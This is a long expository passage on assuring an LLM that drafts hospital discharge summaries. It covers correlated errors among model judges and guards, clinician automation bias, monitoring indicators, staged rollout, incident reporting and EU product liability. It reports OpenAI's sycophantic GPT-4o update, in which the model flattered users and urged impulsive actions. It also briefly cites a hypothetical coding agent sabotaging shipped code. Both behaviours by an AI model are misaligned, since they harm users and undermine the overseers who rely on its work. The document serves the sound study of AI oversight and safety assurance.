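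Engineers call it a common-cause failure when one cause makes two protections fail together. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) warns that this could happen when one GPT model checks clinical text written by another, because the two may share blind spots.

In the 1980s, some engineers hoped to make software more reliable by having separate teams write programs to the same specification and combining the outputs by vote. The classic test of this idea is *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multiversion Programming* (1986), by John Knight and Nancy Leveson. Students at two universities independently wrote 27 versions of a program, and the researchers ran each on a million test inputs. The versions were mostly very reliable, but different programmers had made mistakes in the same difficult places. As a result, the versions failed on the same inputs far more often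 than they would have if their failures had been independent.

A second program can still be useful. Bloomfield and Rushby say there is little doubt that systems with diverse components are generally more reliable than those with only one, but it is difficult to work out how much more reliable. Showing that two very reliable components fail independently would require an impractical number of tests, and some situations are hard for any system to interpret.

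### How often models fail together

Language models also make many of the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average, compared with 33 per cent if they had picked wrong answers at random. Two models from the same company agreed on wrong answers more often, as did two highly accurate models, even from different companies.

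The hospital therefore can't ensure independence by buying its guard from another company. Kim and colleagues found that a model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong. The researchers knew of no publicly stated connection between the two models.

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, studied models as judges, which is closer to the work of a guard. Each judge picked the better of two responses. GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5, from three different companies, were right 91 to 93 per cent of the time. But their errors had an average correlation of 0.56, where 0 means no association and 1 means they always erred together. They made the same error 7.7 times as often as independent judges would have.

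This multiple could be much larger for rarer errors. If two judges each err with probability *p* and their errors have correlation *ρ*, the chance that both err is

p² + ρp(1 − p)

With *p* at 8 per cent and *ρ* at 0.56, both judges err 4.8 per cent of the time, about seven times the 0.64 per cent expected from independent judges. If each errs only 1 per cent of the time and the correlation stays the same, both err 0.56 per cent of the time, 56 times the rate for independent judges. Errors that rare might have a different correlation, but assuming a correlation of zero would be unwise.

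Adding more judges helps less than one might expect. For *n* judges with average correlation *ρ*, Hossain and colleagues calculate the equivalent number of independent judges as

n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

The table applies this to their judges and to a panel from *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026).

| Source | Panel | Judges | Average correlation | Equivalent independent judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
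| Hossain and colleagues | Small open models, each with two prompts | 10 | 0.18 | 3.8 |
| Hossain and colleagues | GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 3 | 0.56 | 1.4 |
| Hossain and colleagues | Six leading models and five small open ones | 11 | 0.19 | 3.8 |
| *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* | Nine language models | 9 | 0.39 | 2.2 |

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, all nine judges were wrong on 51 items, about 5 per cent of the total. If their errors had been independent, this should have happened on fewer than one item.

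Hossain and colleagues found that leading models shared few errors with small open ones, with an average correlation of 0.07. A small model used as a guard could therefore catch errors that a large one misses, but it would also give a hospital many false alarms, because the small models were right only about two-thirds of the time. Independence also doesn't guarantee a better decision. On the first of two question sets, a majority vote of the mixed panel was right 91.5 per cent of the time, compared with 93.3 per cent for the three leading models. On the second, the mixed panel did better, with 71.3 per cent against 68.

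A different kind of guard may not solve the problem either. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) compared language models with another type of automated judge and found that they tended to make the same errors, so using one to back up the other brought only small gains. The data couldn't show whether the shared errors came from similar training, overly literal reading or disagreement among the human raters who supplied the right answers.

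The deployer can get more from several models by looking for disagreement than by taking a majority vote. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models answered multiple-choice questions about the law. The best model answered 90.5 per cent of the questions correctly, but a majority vote of all 15 was right on only 84.3 per cent. Yet at least one model was right on 98.4 per cent. If a lawyer had checked every question on which any model disagreed with the best one, they would have seen at least 83 per cent of the best model's errors, along with many questions it had answered correctly.

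### Clinicians as guards

Errors by the hospital's clinicians may not be independent of a language model's, even though the clinicians don't share its training, because they see its draft before making up their own minds. The clearest experimental evidence in *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, comes from a study by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms. The radiologists saw ratings they believed came from a new AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build confidence, but 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

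| Radiologists' experience | Rated correctly with a correct suggestion | Rated correctly with a wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists rated mammograms incorrectly more than half the time when the AI's suggestion was wrong. The hospital can't apply these percentages to its own clinicians, because rating a mammogram is a different task and the AI system was simulated. The suggestions were also wrong far more often than the hospital's drafts are. Rarer errors would give clinicians less reason to stop trusting the model, so I would expect clinicians to miss a larger share of them.

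Other clinical studies had similar findings. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* describes a simulation in which wrong advice from an AI system made 223 health professionals less accurate than they had been without it. The paper also reports that people defer to AI more when its output is harder to verify, and that explanations don't reliably help and sometimes increase trust in a wrong answer. In *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases*, a model's suggestions helped less experienced physicians, but biased suggestions removed much of the benefit. Asking the model for further analysis didn't restore it.

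*A large language model for complex cardiology care* reports more encouraging evidence from a randomised trial in which general cardiologists worked with a model called AMIE. The cardiologists reported clinically significant hallucinations in 6.5 per cent of its responses but usually identified them, and those with the model made fewer errors overall. This is a good reason to keep a clinician in the process. But the hospital needs its checks to catch 99 per cent of serious errors, and "usually" could mean much less than that.

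Omissions may be especially hard to catch because the clinician has to notice what is missing. In *Evaluation of electronic health record-integrated artificial intelligence chart review*, ten physicians gave 147 sets of comments on AI summaries of patients' records and reported missing or confusing information more often than hallucinations. One summary changed a patient's heart-valve disease from "moderate" to "severe", an error a reader could easily accept without opening the record.

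If a program catches 90 per cent of serious errors and clinicians independently catch 90 per cent of the rest, only 1 per cent get through. But clinicians who know that a program has checked the medicines may read them less carefully. The hospital could ask clinicians to write down the most important medicines before they open the draft. This would make their judgement more independent but use up some of the time the tool saves. *LLM-Generated Lay-Language Protocols for Molecular Tumor Board Patients* notes that reviewers also perform worse under real workload pressure, so the hospital should measure how many errors they catch on an ordinary busy shift.

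### Tasks without a clear right answer

A simple program can compare lists of medicines, but it can't tell whether a summary is misleading about a patient's illness. Bloomfield and Rushby accept that correct answers are hard to specify or check for in open-ended work, such as research or correspondence. The guard will then probably need its own AI, and the hospital will again have to worry that the guard and the model share weaknesses. The guard may also lack the context to apply its rule. In one of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a user asks a model to rewrite some text, and the guard can't tell whether the user is improving their English or disguising plagiarism.

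This objection is right about the quality of open-ended work, but the deployer can often still limit the harm from bad work. A program can't judge whether an agent's letter to a patient is tactful, but it can make sure that the letter goes only to that patient and that a person reads it first. The hospital would then have strong assurance about the letter's recipient but much weaker assurance about its wording. Where bad wording could do serious harm, the hospital may have to keep writing the letters itself.

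### The cost of tight limits

Guards also block good outputs. Suppose the hospital's guard catches 99 per cent of serious errors but wrongly flags 1 per cent of good drafts. In a year it would raise 198 correct alarms and about 2,000 false ones, so only one alarm in 11 would be real. Clinicians might then dismiss alarms without reading the draft, and the guard would prevent far fewer errors.

Bloomfield and Rushby describe the same trade-off in self-driving cars. Emergency braking is simple enough to assure, but a car that brakes hard for every cardboard box is unpleasant and may cause accidents. They suggest using several simple guards, each for a narrow set of circumstances, and a detector that selects the right one. In the hospital, a guard for routine surgery could require the patient's regular medicines to stay the same, while one for heart patients could allow changes a doctor has recorded.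 This should reduce false alarms, but the detector would also need assurance, since the wrong guard could pass a dangerous draft.

For some products, the limits may remove most of the value. An agent that a hospital buys to save staff time may save very little if a person has to approve every action. Staff might also turn to other tools. *Trusted but Not Fully Verified* notes that people can open a generative AI tool in a browser without their employer formally deciding to deploy it. The hospital's guards don't protect against errors in text that a clinician has pasted in from such a tool.

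### Harm from acceptable outputs

A guard that examines one output at a time can miss harm that builds up over several. Suppose a hospital's agent orders repeat prescriptions for a strong painkiller. Each order is within the permitted dose, but five orders in a fortnight give the patient enough to take a fatal overdose. The hospital can prevent this by having the guard add up recent orders and refuse any that would take the total over a set limit.

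It's harder to set a limit when the harm falls on a group. An agent that offers appointments by text message might give the earliest ones to whoever replies first. Each booking would be acceptable on its own, but older patients who rarely look at their phones would wait longer. To detect this, the hospital would have to compare waiting times across groups while the agent was in use. Bloomfield and Rushby are particularly concerned about slow harms of this kind across society, such as gradual unemployment or the spread of mediocre information. No single deployer could stop these with a guard.

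### What the developer can supply

Bloomfield and Rushby recommend that developers provide interfaces that let customers add their own checks, including human review, review by a different model and fixed rules. For an agent, the most useful interface would pause the agent before each action until the customer's software approves it. For discharge summaries, the developer could return each drug's name, dose and frequency in separate fields, so a conventional program could compare them with the pharmacy's list.

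Many developers also build safeguards into the model. These can reduce errors, but Bloomfield and Rushby argue that they are hard to treat as independent because they rely on the model's interpretation of its input. The two also fear that as models improve, customers will trust the built-in safeguards and drop their external checks.

Developers could also help customers choose a guard by publishing data on which models fail together. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) describes a way to measure this. Each model answers every question five times, which gives 25 pairs of answers per question for any two models. The researchers count the pairs in which both models give the same wrong answer and compare that count with the number expected by chance, given how often each model errs and how often other models' wrong answers coincide.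 A developer could run such tests on its own models, and an independent institute could compare models from different companies. Developers could also disclose when they build a model from another or train it on another's output, since either could give the two models the same weaknesses.

The hospital would still have to test its guard on the model's own errors. Deleting drugs from good drafts, as in the test of the clinicians, is quicker, but the deletions don't depend on the model's weaknesses. A guard might catch 99 per cent of them and still miss a tenth of the model's real errors. Collecting real errors is slow, though. If one draft in 1,000 contained a serious error, then even if the guard missed none during the test, the hospital's pharmacists would have to read about 30,000 drafts to show with 95 per cent confidence that it misses fewer than a tenth of the errors, and about 300,000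 to show that it misses fewer than 1 per cent.

A developer could collect genuine errors much faster from its own tests and from customers who agree to share theirs. It could then remove patients' details from the faulty drafts and give them to every customer for testing guards. The collection would contain only errors that somebody had noticed, so a guard could pass the test and still miss the same kinds of errors that all the contributors had missed.

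## Monitoring after deployment and passing on warnings

Some errors will get past the hospital's guards and clinicians, and the hospital can learn about them only while the tool is in use. The simplest way is to monitor the outputs, for example by having a pharmacist compare a sample of drafts with patients' records. The hospital can also check whether the assumptions of its assurance case still hold, such as whether clinicians catch as many omissions as they did before the launch. Incident reporting begins with a harm or a near miss. If a family doctor rings to say that a summary left out a blood thinner, the hospital has to find the cause and warn anyone else who could have the same problem.

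A hospital that did only one of these could miss a serious deterioration. If the drafts stay as good as ever but clinicians start to skim them, serious errors will reach patients more often, while the pharmacist's samples of drafts will show no change.

### Safety performance indicators

UL 4600, a safety standard for self-driving cars and other autonomous products, requires companies to monitor their assumptions with safety performance indicators. Koopman and Kane (2021), in *A More Precise Definition for ANSI/UL 4600 Safety Performance Indicators (SPIs)*, explain that an indicator consists of a measured quantity, a threshold, and a link to a claim in the safety case. If the quantity crosses the threshold, the claim has failed, and the engineers have to find out what they missed in their argument. How smoothly a self-driving taxi takes corners isn't an indicator, because it may have little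 to do with crashes. A camera's 1 per cent miss rate isn't an indicator either, until somebody works out how many misses the car's other sensors can make up for.

Bloomfield and Rushby give the example of a car that must not hit pedestrians. A supporting claim might be that it keeps at least one metre away from them. If one car often comes closer, its sensors may be dirty, but if the whole fleet does, the design or the safety case is probably at fault. The number of times cars come too close is a leading indicator, because it can give a warning before a collision happens, while the number of collisions is a lagging indicator. UL 4600 doesn't let companies rely on lagging indicators alone, as Ratiu, Rohlinger and colleagues (2024) point out in *Towards an Argument Pattern for the Use of Safety Performance Indicators*.

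The hospital could start with these indicators:

| Claim | What the hospital measures | Threshold | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| The model omits a medicine from at most 5 in 1,000 drafts | Omissions in 2,000 randomly chosen drafts each month | 11 or more | Leading |
| Clinicians miss at most 1 omission in 500 | Omissions they miss each month in 500 drafts from which the hospital has deliberately removed a drug | 4 or more | Leading |
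| At most 1 in 100,000 signed summaries contains a serious error | Serious errors that anyone notices in each batch of 60,000 signed summaries | 2 or more | Lagging |

If omissions were the only serious errors, the claims about the model and the clinicians would together imply the claim about signed summaries, since 5/1,000 × 1/500 = 1/100,000.

The thresholds allow for chance variation. If the omission rate stayed at the 3 per 1,000 drafts the pharmacist originally found, a monthly sample would contain 11 or more omissions only about 4 per cent of the time, so the hospital would get a false alarm roughly every two years. If the rate doubled, about two in three samples would reach the threshold.

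An indicator can also stay within its threshold while the claim is false. Clinicians might catch nearly all the drugs that the hospital removes but miss the ones that the model omits, which may be harder to spot. Ratiu and colleagues therefore suggest watching for losses that occur while the indicators for the supporting claims look normal. If people noticed two serious errors in a batch but both monthly indicators were fine, the hospital would know that it was failing to measure something important, perhaps wrong doses.

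### How long a warning takes

Suppose serious errors rise to ten times the tolerated rate, or one in 10,000 signed summaries, and people notice half of them. The hospital will then hear of one error per 20,000 summaries on average. The chance that it hears of at least one among *n* summaries is

1 − (1 − 1/20,000)^n

which reaches 95 per cent when *n* is about 60,000. The hospital takes 110 days to produce that many summaries, and about six of them will contain a serious error.

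Even if the error rate stays at the tolerated level, the hospital has a 26 per cent chance of receiving at least one report of a serious error in the same 110 days.

| Serious errors noticed in 60,000 summaries | Chance at the tolerated rate | Chance at ten times that rate |
|---|---|---|
| None | 74% | 5% |
| One | 22% | 15% |
| Two or more | 4% | 80% |

One report is therefore little evidence either way. Exactly one report over the whole period is slightly more likely at the tolerated rate than at the higher one. Two reports are much stronger evidence that something is wrong, so the hospital's threshold is two. It should still investigate the first, since it may be able to fix the cause.

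The number of serious errors that occur before the hospital has a 95 per cent chance of hearing about one depends only on the share that people notice. The number is 3 divided by that share, so it is three if people notice every error, six if they notice half, and 30 if they notice a tenth.

Hospitals can prevent many serious errors by pooling their reports. If ten similar hospitals use the same tool, they produce 60,000 summaries in 11 days, with about six serious errors. If each hospital instead waits 110 days to gather as much evidence alone, there will be about 60 serious errors across the ten.

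### Releasing the tool in stages

The hospital could limit the damage through confidence bootstrapping, in which it starts with one ward and expands after each failure-free period. Bloomfield and Rushby give figures for a system that must run for a billion hours over the lifetime of all its copies. Few copies operate in the first year, so the company might need confidence in only 100,000 hours. If the company already has good reason to think the system has no serious faults, 10,000 hours of failure-free tests can provide that confidence. The first year's experience then supports running more copies in the second year, and so on.

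Philip Koopman objects that early users carry extra risk. In the first year the company can justify only a fairly high limit on the failure rate. The early users' experience then supports a lower limit, which benefits later users. Bloomfield and Rushby concede this but think bootstrapping is ethical, because the risk is tolerable from the start and later evidence only reduces the estimate of it. Koopman accepts bootstrapping when it rests on justified prior confidence, but not when a company has only tests and accumulated experience.

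The hospital is in the weaker position because it knows that its model has faults. Each time it expands use of the model, it exposes more patients to a risk of serious errors that its results so far can't rule out. Suppose the model produces 3,000 summaries on one ward without a serious error, and the hospital then expands to 30,000. By the rule of three, the first stage shows only that the rate of serious errors is probably below one in 1,000, so there could be up to 30 in the second stage. If the second stage is also free of serious errors, there could still be about 18 in the first full year.

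The hospital can partly answer Koopman's objection by giving its early patients more protection. Pharmacists could check each of the first 3,000 summaries before it leaves the hospital, which would take about 250 hours. This would probably make the early patients safer than the later ones, but the hospital couldn't afford the same check for 200,000 summaries a year.

### The GPT-4o update

On Thursday 24 April 2025, OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model flattered users, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. The release finished on Friday, and by Sunday user feedback and internal signals had made the problem clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions late that night, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which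 took about 24 hours. OpenAI didn't say how many people received sycophantic answers, but its *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* reported that ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users.

OpenAI's behavioural tests of the update generally looked good, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI gave more weight to the users' reactions. It had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had been discussing the risk for some time. A developer can therefore know about a failure mode and still leave it out of the tests it uses to decide whether to release a model.

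The cause was also hard to anticipate. OpenAI had combined several changes that each looked beneficial alone, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together these changes weakened the signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

### Anthropic's three serving faults

A developer can also degrade a model's answers without retraining it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three overlapping faults in the software and servers that run its Claude models.

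| Fault | Began | Known extent | Correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Some requests went to servers set up for much longer inputs | 5 August | 0.8% of requests to Sonnet 4 at first, 16% in the worst hour | Fix released on 4 September |
| Servers sometimes chose very unlikely tokens, such as Thai characters in an English answer | 25 August | Some requests to three models; no percentage published | Reversed by 2 September |
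| Servers sometimes discarded the most probable token | 25–26 August | Confirmed in Haiku 3.5, suspected in two other models | Reversed on 4 September for Haiku 3.5, later for the others |

About 30 per cent of the people who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, during the misrouting had at least one message sent to the wrong kind of server. Some had many messages misrouted, because the system tended to send a user's later messages to the same server as the first.

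Users began complaining in early August, but Anthropic couldn't distinguish their reports from the usual variation in feedback and didn't open an investigation until late August. Its evaluations had missed the faults, partly because Claude often recovers from an isolated mistake. The symptoms also differed between platforms. The misrouting grew much worse after a routine change on 29 August, but engineers didn't immediately connect that change with the complaints. A temporary fix for a different problem had hidden one fault for months, until Anthropic removed the fix.

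The notices to customers were incomplete at first. One that Willison quotes described a problem in Claude Opus 4.1 that lasted 56.5 hours. On 12 September, Anthropic's *Model output quality* (2025), a page of status notices, reported no ongoing issues, but according to the post-mortem, the routing fix didn't fully reach Google's cloud service until 16 September or Amazon's until 18 September. Misrouting peaked at 0.18 per cent of Sonnet 4 requests on Amazon's service and stayed below 0.0004 per cent on Google's, so few customers on either can have noticed, and a hospital's exposure depended on where it bought the model.

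Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces another wave of complaints, in spring 2026, to three changes in its products, which didn't affect the API. One was an instruction telling the model to keep its answers short. Several weeks of testing found no harm, but in broader tests run after users complained, scores on one test fell by 3 per cent.

These are the developers' own accounts of faults they chose to explain, so they don't show how common such faults are, but they do show how much developers depend on users to notice problems. A user will notice Thai characters in an English answer at once, but a clinician may not notice that a fluent draft omits the patient's blood thinner.

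### What each side can see

*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, a report by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026) for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), draws on three workshops and 87 papers. It divides monitoring into six categories, which cover whether a system works as intended, provides consistent service, suits the people who use it, resists attack, complies with the rules and has good effects on a large scale. The report records experts' views and doesn't test monitoring methods, but many of the obstacles it describes would affect the hospital.

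The developer knows when it changes the model or the serving software, and it can spot a pattern across thousands of customers. But it doesn't see the clinician's corrections or what happened to the patient. If the hospital runs the model on its own computers, the developer may see nothing. The hospital can see its own corrections and complaints, but not those from other hospitals.

Rao and colleagues cite a warning that activity logs may contain personal data that organisations can't legally share without consent, and that developers' privacy promises to business customers may also prevent sharing. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its investigation because they limited when engineers could look at conversations that users hadn't reported. Patients would probably want such limits, even though they may make a fault last longer.

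Removing names doesn't always make records anonymous, since timestamps and other details can still identify people. A rare drug and a discharge date might be enough. For most purposes, the hospital could instead share the model version, the number of drafts it checked and the number of omissions it found. To help the developer reproduce a fault, the hospital could write a fictional patient's record that triggers the same omission.

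Rao and colleagues also report that people often lack the correct answers they need to judge live outputs, or get them late and at high cost. Automatic surveys don't solve this problem, because most people ignore them and those who respond tend to be unhappy. The hospital could instead record every correction that clinicians make to a draft, which takes them no extra time. But this would capture only the errors they notice, so the hospital still needs the pharmacist's random samples.

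### When the hospital has to test again

The hospital should decide in advance which events will make it repeat its tests, a process that engineers call revalidation.

| Event | Who usually knows first | What the hospital should do |
|---|---|---|
| New model version | Developer | Compare omission rates on the same extracts and retest the guard |
| Change in serving software | Developer or host | Compare new drafts with saved ones, and count omissions if they differ |
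| New instructions to the model | Hospital or its software supplier | Count omissions again |
| New record system or type of ward | Hospital | Repeat the hazard analysis and test on the new records |
| An indicator crosses its threshold | Hospital | Find the cause and test the claim again |
| Warning from another customer | Developer or the other customer | Search past summaries for the same fault |

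Under UL 4600, a company that updates its software must consider whether to update its indicators, and must record which configuration each measurement came from. The hospital should do the same. If it combined a year of good results from an old version with two weeks from a new one, the average could hide a sharp rise in omissions.

When the developer replaces or retires a version, the hospital needs enough notice to compare the old version with the new one. To detect a doubling of the omission rate, it would have to check about 7,800 drafts from each version. This would take 1,300 hours in total, or about a month for ten pharmacists. Testing the limit on serious errors would take 18 months, longer than any realistic notice period, so for that claim the hospital has to rely on guards and clinicians whose performance it can measure separately.

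OpenAI didn't announce its April update to GPT-4o because it expected the effect to be subtle. It has since promised to announce even subtle changes to the models in ChatGPT and to explain the known limitations of each update. But developers can announce only the changes they think might matter, and Anthropic had no reason to tell customers about a routine change in how it distributed requests.

The hospital can look for unannounced changes by running a fixed set of extracts every day, but it would easily miss a small fault. If it ran 50 extracts a day and 0.8 per cent of requests went to the wrong servers, only about three test requests a week would be affected, and the resulting drafts might look normal.

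### Duties to report incidents

The EU AI Act requires providers and deployers of high-risk systems to report serious incidents, which include deaths, serious harm to health and serious damage to property. Under Article 73, the provider must tell the national authorities within 15 days of learning of the incident, or within ten if someone has died. Under Article 26, a deployer that identifies a serious incident must immediately inform the provider, and then the authorities. In practice, these duties will probably begin only when the postponed high-risk rules do. If the hospital's tool were high-risk because it was a medical device, Article 73 would cover only breaches of fundamental rights, and injuries to patients would be reported under the existing rules for medical devices.

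Article 55 requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents to the AI Office without undue delay. The Code of Practice sets deadlines for the first report: two days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious security breach, ten for a death and 15 for serious harm to someone's health. A developer often can't know of such harm unless a deployer reports it, so signatories also agree to tell downstream firms and users how to report incidents.

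These rules leave out most of what would help another hospital. If a clinician notices that a draft omits a blood thinner and corrects it, no serious incident has occurred, so nobody has to report it. The reports also go to authorities, who may not pass them on to other customers. Even a hospital that wants to share a warning may not know where to send it. Participants in the NIST workshops were unsure where to report bad model behaviour, as opposed to an ordinary security flaw, and existing incident databases each use their own criteria. Rao and colleagues cite earlier work by Longpre and colleagues that found no central body to receive reports and no infrastructure for responding collectively to serious flaws.

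### Learning from aviation

Commercial aviation both monitors aircraft in service and passes on warnings. Bloomfield and Rushby describe how airlines and manufacturers promptly report incidents as well as accidents, and how investigators examine them without seeking to punish anyone. The American regulator can then order every operator of that aircraft to correct the fault or work around it. In extreme cases it can ground the fleet, as it did with the Boeing 737 MAX in 2019. Bloomfield and Rushby cite a statistical model by Bishop in which finding and repairing faults makes a fleet significantly safer in the long run, even if the aircraft keep flying after a fault is found and some repairs are imperfect.

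A similar system for AI models could work as follows. A hospital notices that a model's draft summaries leave out drugs that a surgeon has paused for a few days. The hospital sends a central body a short report with the model version, the relevant instructions, a fictional patient record that reproduces the omission, and the number of drafts it has checked. The body asks the developer to confirm the fault and warns other customers, who search their own past summaries for the same omission. If the report describes a way to attack the model, the body warns the developer first and delays publication.

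The comparison with aviation has limits. Aircraft of one type are alike, so a fault in one is a good reason to inspect the others. Two hospitals with the same model may use different instructions and record formats, so a fault at one may never appear at the other. A central body could also receive thousands of trivial complaints about a popular model. And a developer can't correct a trained model as precisely as an engineer can replace a part, so a repair may cause new errors elsewhere.

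Some participants in the NIST workshops said that people lack incentives to report incidents and may want to hide information that makes them look bad. A hospital might fear that its report would become evidence in a lawsuit. Aviation partly addresses these problems by making reports compulsory and investigating them dispassionately. A voluntary scheme for AI would probably need to give those who report some protection.

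### Harm that a warning can't prevent

A warning prompted by a patient's injury comes too late to help that patient, however quickly it is issued. Bloomfield and Rushby think that learning from failures suits new technologies when some failures are acceptable, but not when the harm is irreversible or grave enough to affect all of society. In those cases, they would use monitoring only to detect near misses, so that people can act before the first disaster.

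Stopping the system may not stop the harm either. Barrett and colleagues include code already in shipped products among the timing problems they raise for RobotCorp. The company could withdraw its coding agent within minutes of discovering sabotage, but robots in customers' factories would still be running the code the agent had written. The hospital's problem is milder, but family doctors may keep prescribing from a faulty summary until somebody sends them a correction.

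Harm is harder to detect when nobody connects it to its cause. Suppose a summary omits a blood thinner, the family doctor doesn't renew it and the patient has a stroke five months later. The doctor may attribute the stroke to age and heart disease. If people trace only one such error in 20 back to the summary, about 60 must occur before the hospital has a 95 per cent chance of hearing about one. Harm spread thinly over thousands of people is even harder to detect, because no single case looks unusual.

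The hospital could search for hidden errors of this kind. Three months after discharge, it could check whether patients on blood thinners were still collecting their prescriptions, and investigate those who had stopped. This would uncover some omissions before they caused a stroke, but only for drugs that somebody had thought to follow up.

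## How current law divides liability between developer and deployer

Suppose the hospital traces a patient's stroke to a summary that left out a blood thinner. The patient could seek compensation from the hospital, the company that sold it the summary software, or the developer of the model inside that software. Each can blame another, because the hospital chose the tool, the company wrote the model's instructions, and the developer trained the model that left out the drug.

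The patient can usually make two kinds of claim. In a negligence claim, the patient has to show that somebody's failure to take reasonable care caused the injury. In a strict product liability claim, the patient has to show that a product defect caused the injury, but doesn't have to show that anyone was careless. The contracts between the businesses then affect how they divide any compensation owed.

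### Negligence and foreseeable harm

An analysis for the California Legislature (2025) gives the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through "want of ordinary care or skill". Courts don't usually expect anyone to guard against harm that a reasonable person couldn't have foreseen, so liability depends heavily on how broadly they describe the harm. Perhaps nobody foresaw that the model would omit a drug because a surgeon had paused it for two days, but anyone could have foreseen that it might omit a drug. If a court describes the harm as broadly as "the output is wrong", every model failure is foreseeable.

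Florida law describes foreseeable risk fairly broadly. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies* (2025), a ruling about a chatbot app, the US District Court for the Middle District of Florida explained that a duty of care arises when an activity creates "a generalized and foreseeable risk of harming others" and the defendant is in a position to control that risk. Under this rule, a patient wouldn't have to show that anyone had thought of paused drugs.

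The patient would still have to identify what a careful developer or hospital would have done differently. With a conventional program, this might be correcting a known bug. With a language model, it's more promising to point to a precaution that works whatever triggers the failure. A hospital that never compared summaries with the pharmacy's list would have a weak defence if its only argument was that nobody knew why the model left drugs out.

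Teichmann (2026), in *General-Purpose AI under the EU AI Act*, expects courts to ask who controlled the relevant aspect of the system and who could have foreseen the harm. A developer can foresee general risks, such as a model producing false information, while a hospital can foresee that its doctors may rely too much on the tool and can train them not to. Teichmann thinks that dividing duties this way stops each party from blaming the other. That seems optimistic in the case of the missing blood thinner, because the developer knew that models omit things and the hospital knew that surgeons pause drugs, but neither had connected the two facts.

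### Strict liability in the EU

The European Parliament and Council of the European Union's *Directive on liability for defective products and repealing Council Directive 85/374/EEC* (2024), usually called the revised Product Liability Directive, will replace EU rules that date from 1985. It makes manufacturers liable for injuries from defective products even if they took all reasonable care. According to the European Parliament's *Liability for defective products*, it will cover products that companies place on the market or put into service after 9 December 2026. The 1985 rules still apply to older products, and under them it is uncertain whether software is a product.

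The new directive makes clear that software is a product, whether customers install it or use it over the internet, and that the developer of an AI system is a manufacturer. Information isn't a product, so the directive wouldn't cover an e-book that gave the wrong dose. A developer might argue that a bad summary is only information too, but the patient would be complaining about the program that wrote it.

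A component can be intangible, and the term includes a digital service that a product needs to perform one of its functions. A model behind an API fits this description well, since the summary software couldn't write anything without it. If a defect in the model makes the tool defective, the developer is liable as the maker of the component, and so is the company that built the model into its tool.

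| Arrangement | Manufacturer of the tool | Maker of the model as a component |
|---|---|---|
| The hospital buys finished software that uses a commercial model | Software company | Developer |
| The hospital builds its own tool on a commercial model | Hospital | Developer |
| The hospital builds its own tool on an open-source model from a non-commercial project | Hospital | Nobody is liable in this role |

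The hospital counts as a manufacturer in the last two rows because the directive includes organisations that develop a product for their own use. Public hospitals probably aren't exempt, since the preamble mentions products made for publicly funded services. In the last row, the hospital is liable even for defects in the model, because the directive excludes free and open-source software developed or supplied outside commercial activity. It's less clear how courts will treat a company that gives away a model's weights to attract paying customers.

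### What counts as a defect

Under the directive, a product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public has a right to expect or that the law requires. An engineer can often compare a faulty valve with its drawings, but a language model has no equivalent, and all models make mistakes. The directive doesn't set a tolerable error rate. A court might decide that the public has a right to expect a tool that lets through at most one serious error in 100,000 summaries, or merely a tool that makes fewer errors than a tired doctor.

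The directive limits some of the excuses a manufacturer could offer. The preamble says that a company can't avoid liability "simply by listing all conceivable side effects of a product", so a developer would gain little protection from a complete list of failure modes, even if it could write one. A manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for any harm that behaviour causes. The preamble also treats a machine user's lapse of concentration as foreseeable. A clinician who skims a draft after seeing many good ones is a similar case, so the software company may not be able to argue that clinicians should have read every line.

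If a product's purpose is to prevent damage, the court must take into account any failure to do so. If the hospital had bought a separate program to check each summary against the pharmacy's list, and that program had passed the summary that left out the blood thinner, the program's maker could also be liable.

Only individuals can claim compensation under the directive, and only for certain kinds of harm, mainly death, injury (including medically recognised psychological harm) and damage to property that they don't use exclusively for work. It doesn't cover purely financial losses, breaches of privacy or discrimination, so a job applicant rejected by a biased model would have to claim under other laws.

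### Getting the evidence

A patient who presents enough facts to make the claim plausible can ask the court to order the defendant to disclose relevant evidence. The court can require the defendant to compile new documents and to present the evidence in a form that is easy to understand. It must protect trade secrets, which it can do by limiting who sees them. The patient might therefore obtain the item-level test results that the developer refused to give the hospital before the hospital bought the tool. But the directive leaves disclosure by anyone outside the lawsuit to national law, so a patient who sues only the software company may not be able to get the developer's records.

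The patient normally has to prove the defect, the injury and the causal link between them. The court must presume a defect in three situations: the defendant doesn't disclose evidence as required, the product breaks a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent that kind of injury, or an obvious malfunction in ordinary use caused the injury. The preamble's example of an obvious malfunction is an exploding glass bottle. The patient could argue that omitting a drug that was in the extract is just as obvious, and the company could reply that it sold the tool for writing drafts that a clinician would check.

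If the product is defective and the injury is the kind that such a defect typically causes, the court must also presume that the defect caused it. This presumption seems likely to cover a stroke that follows an omitted blood thinner, although strokes have many other causes.

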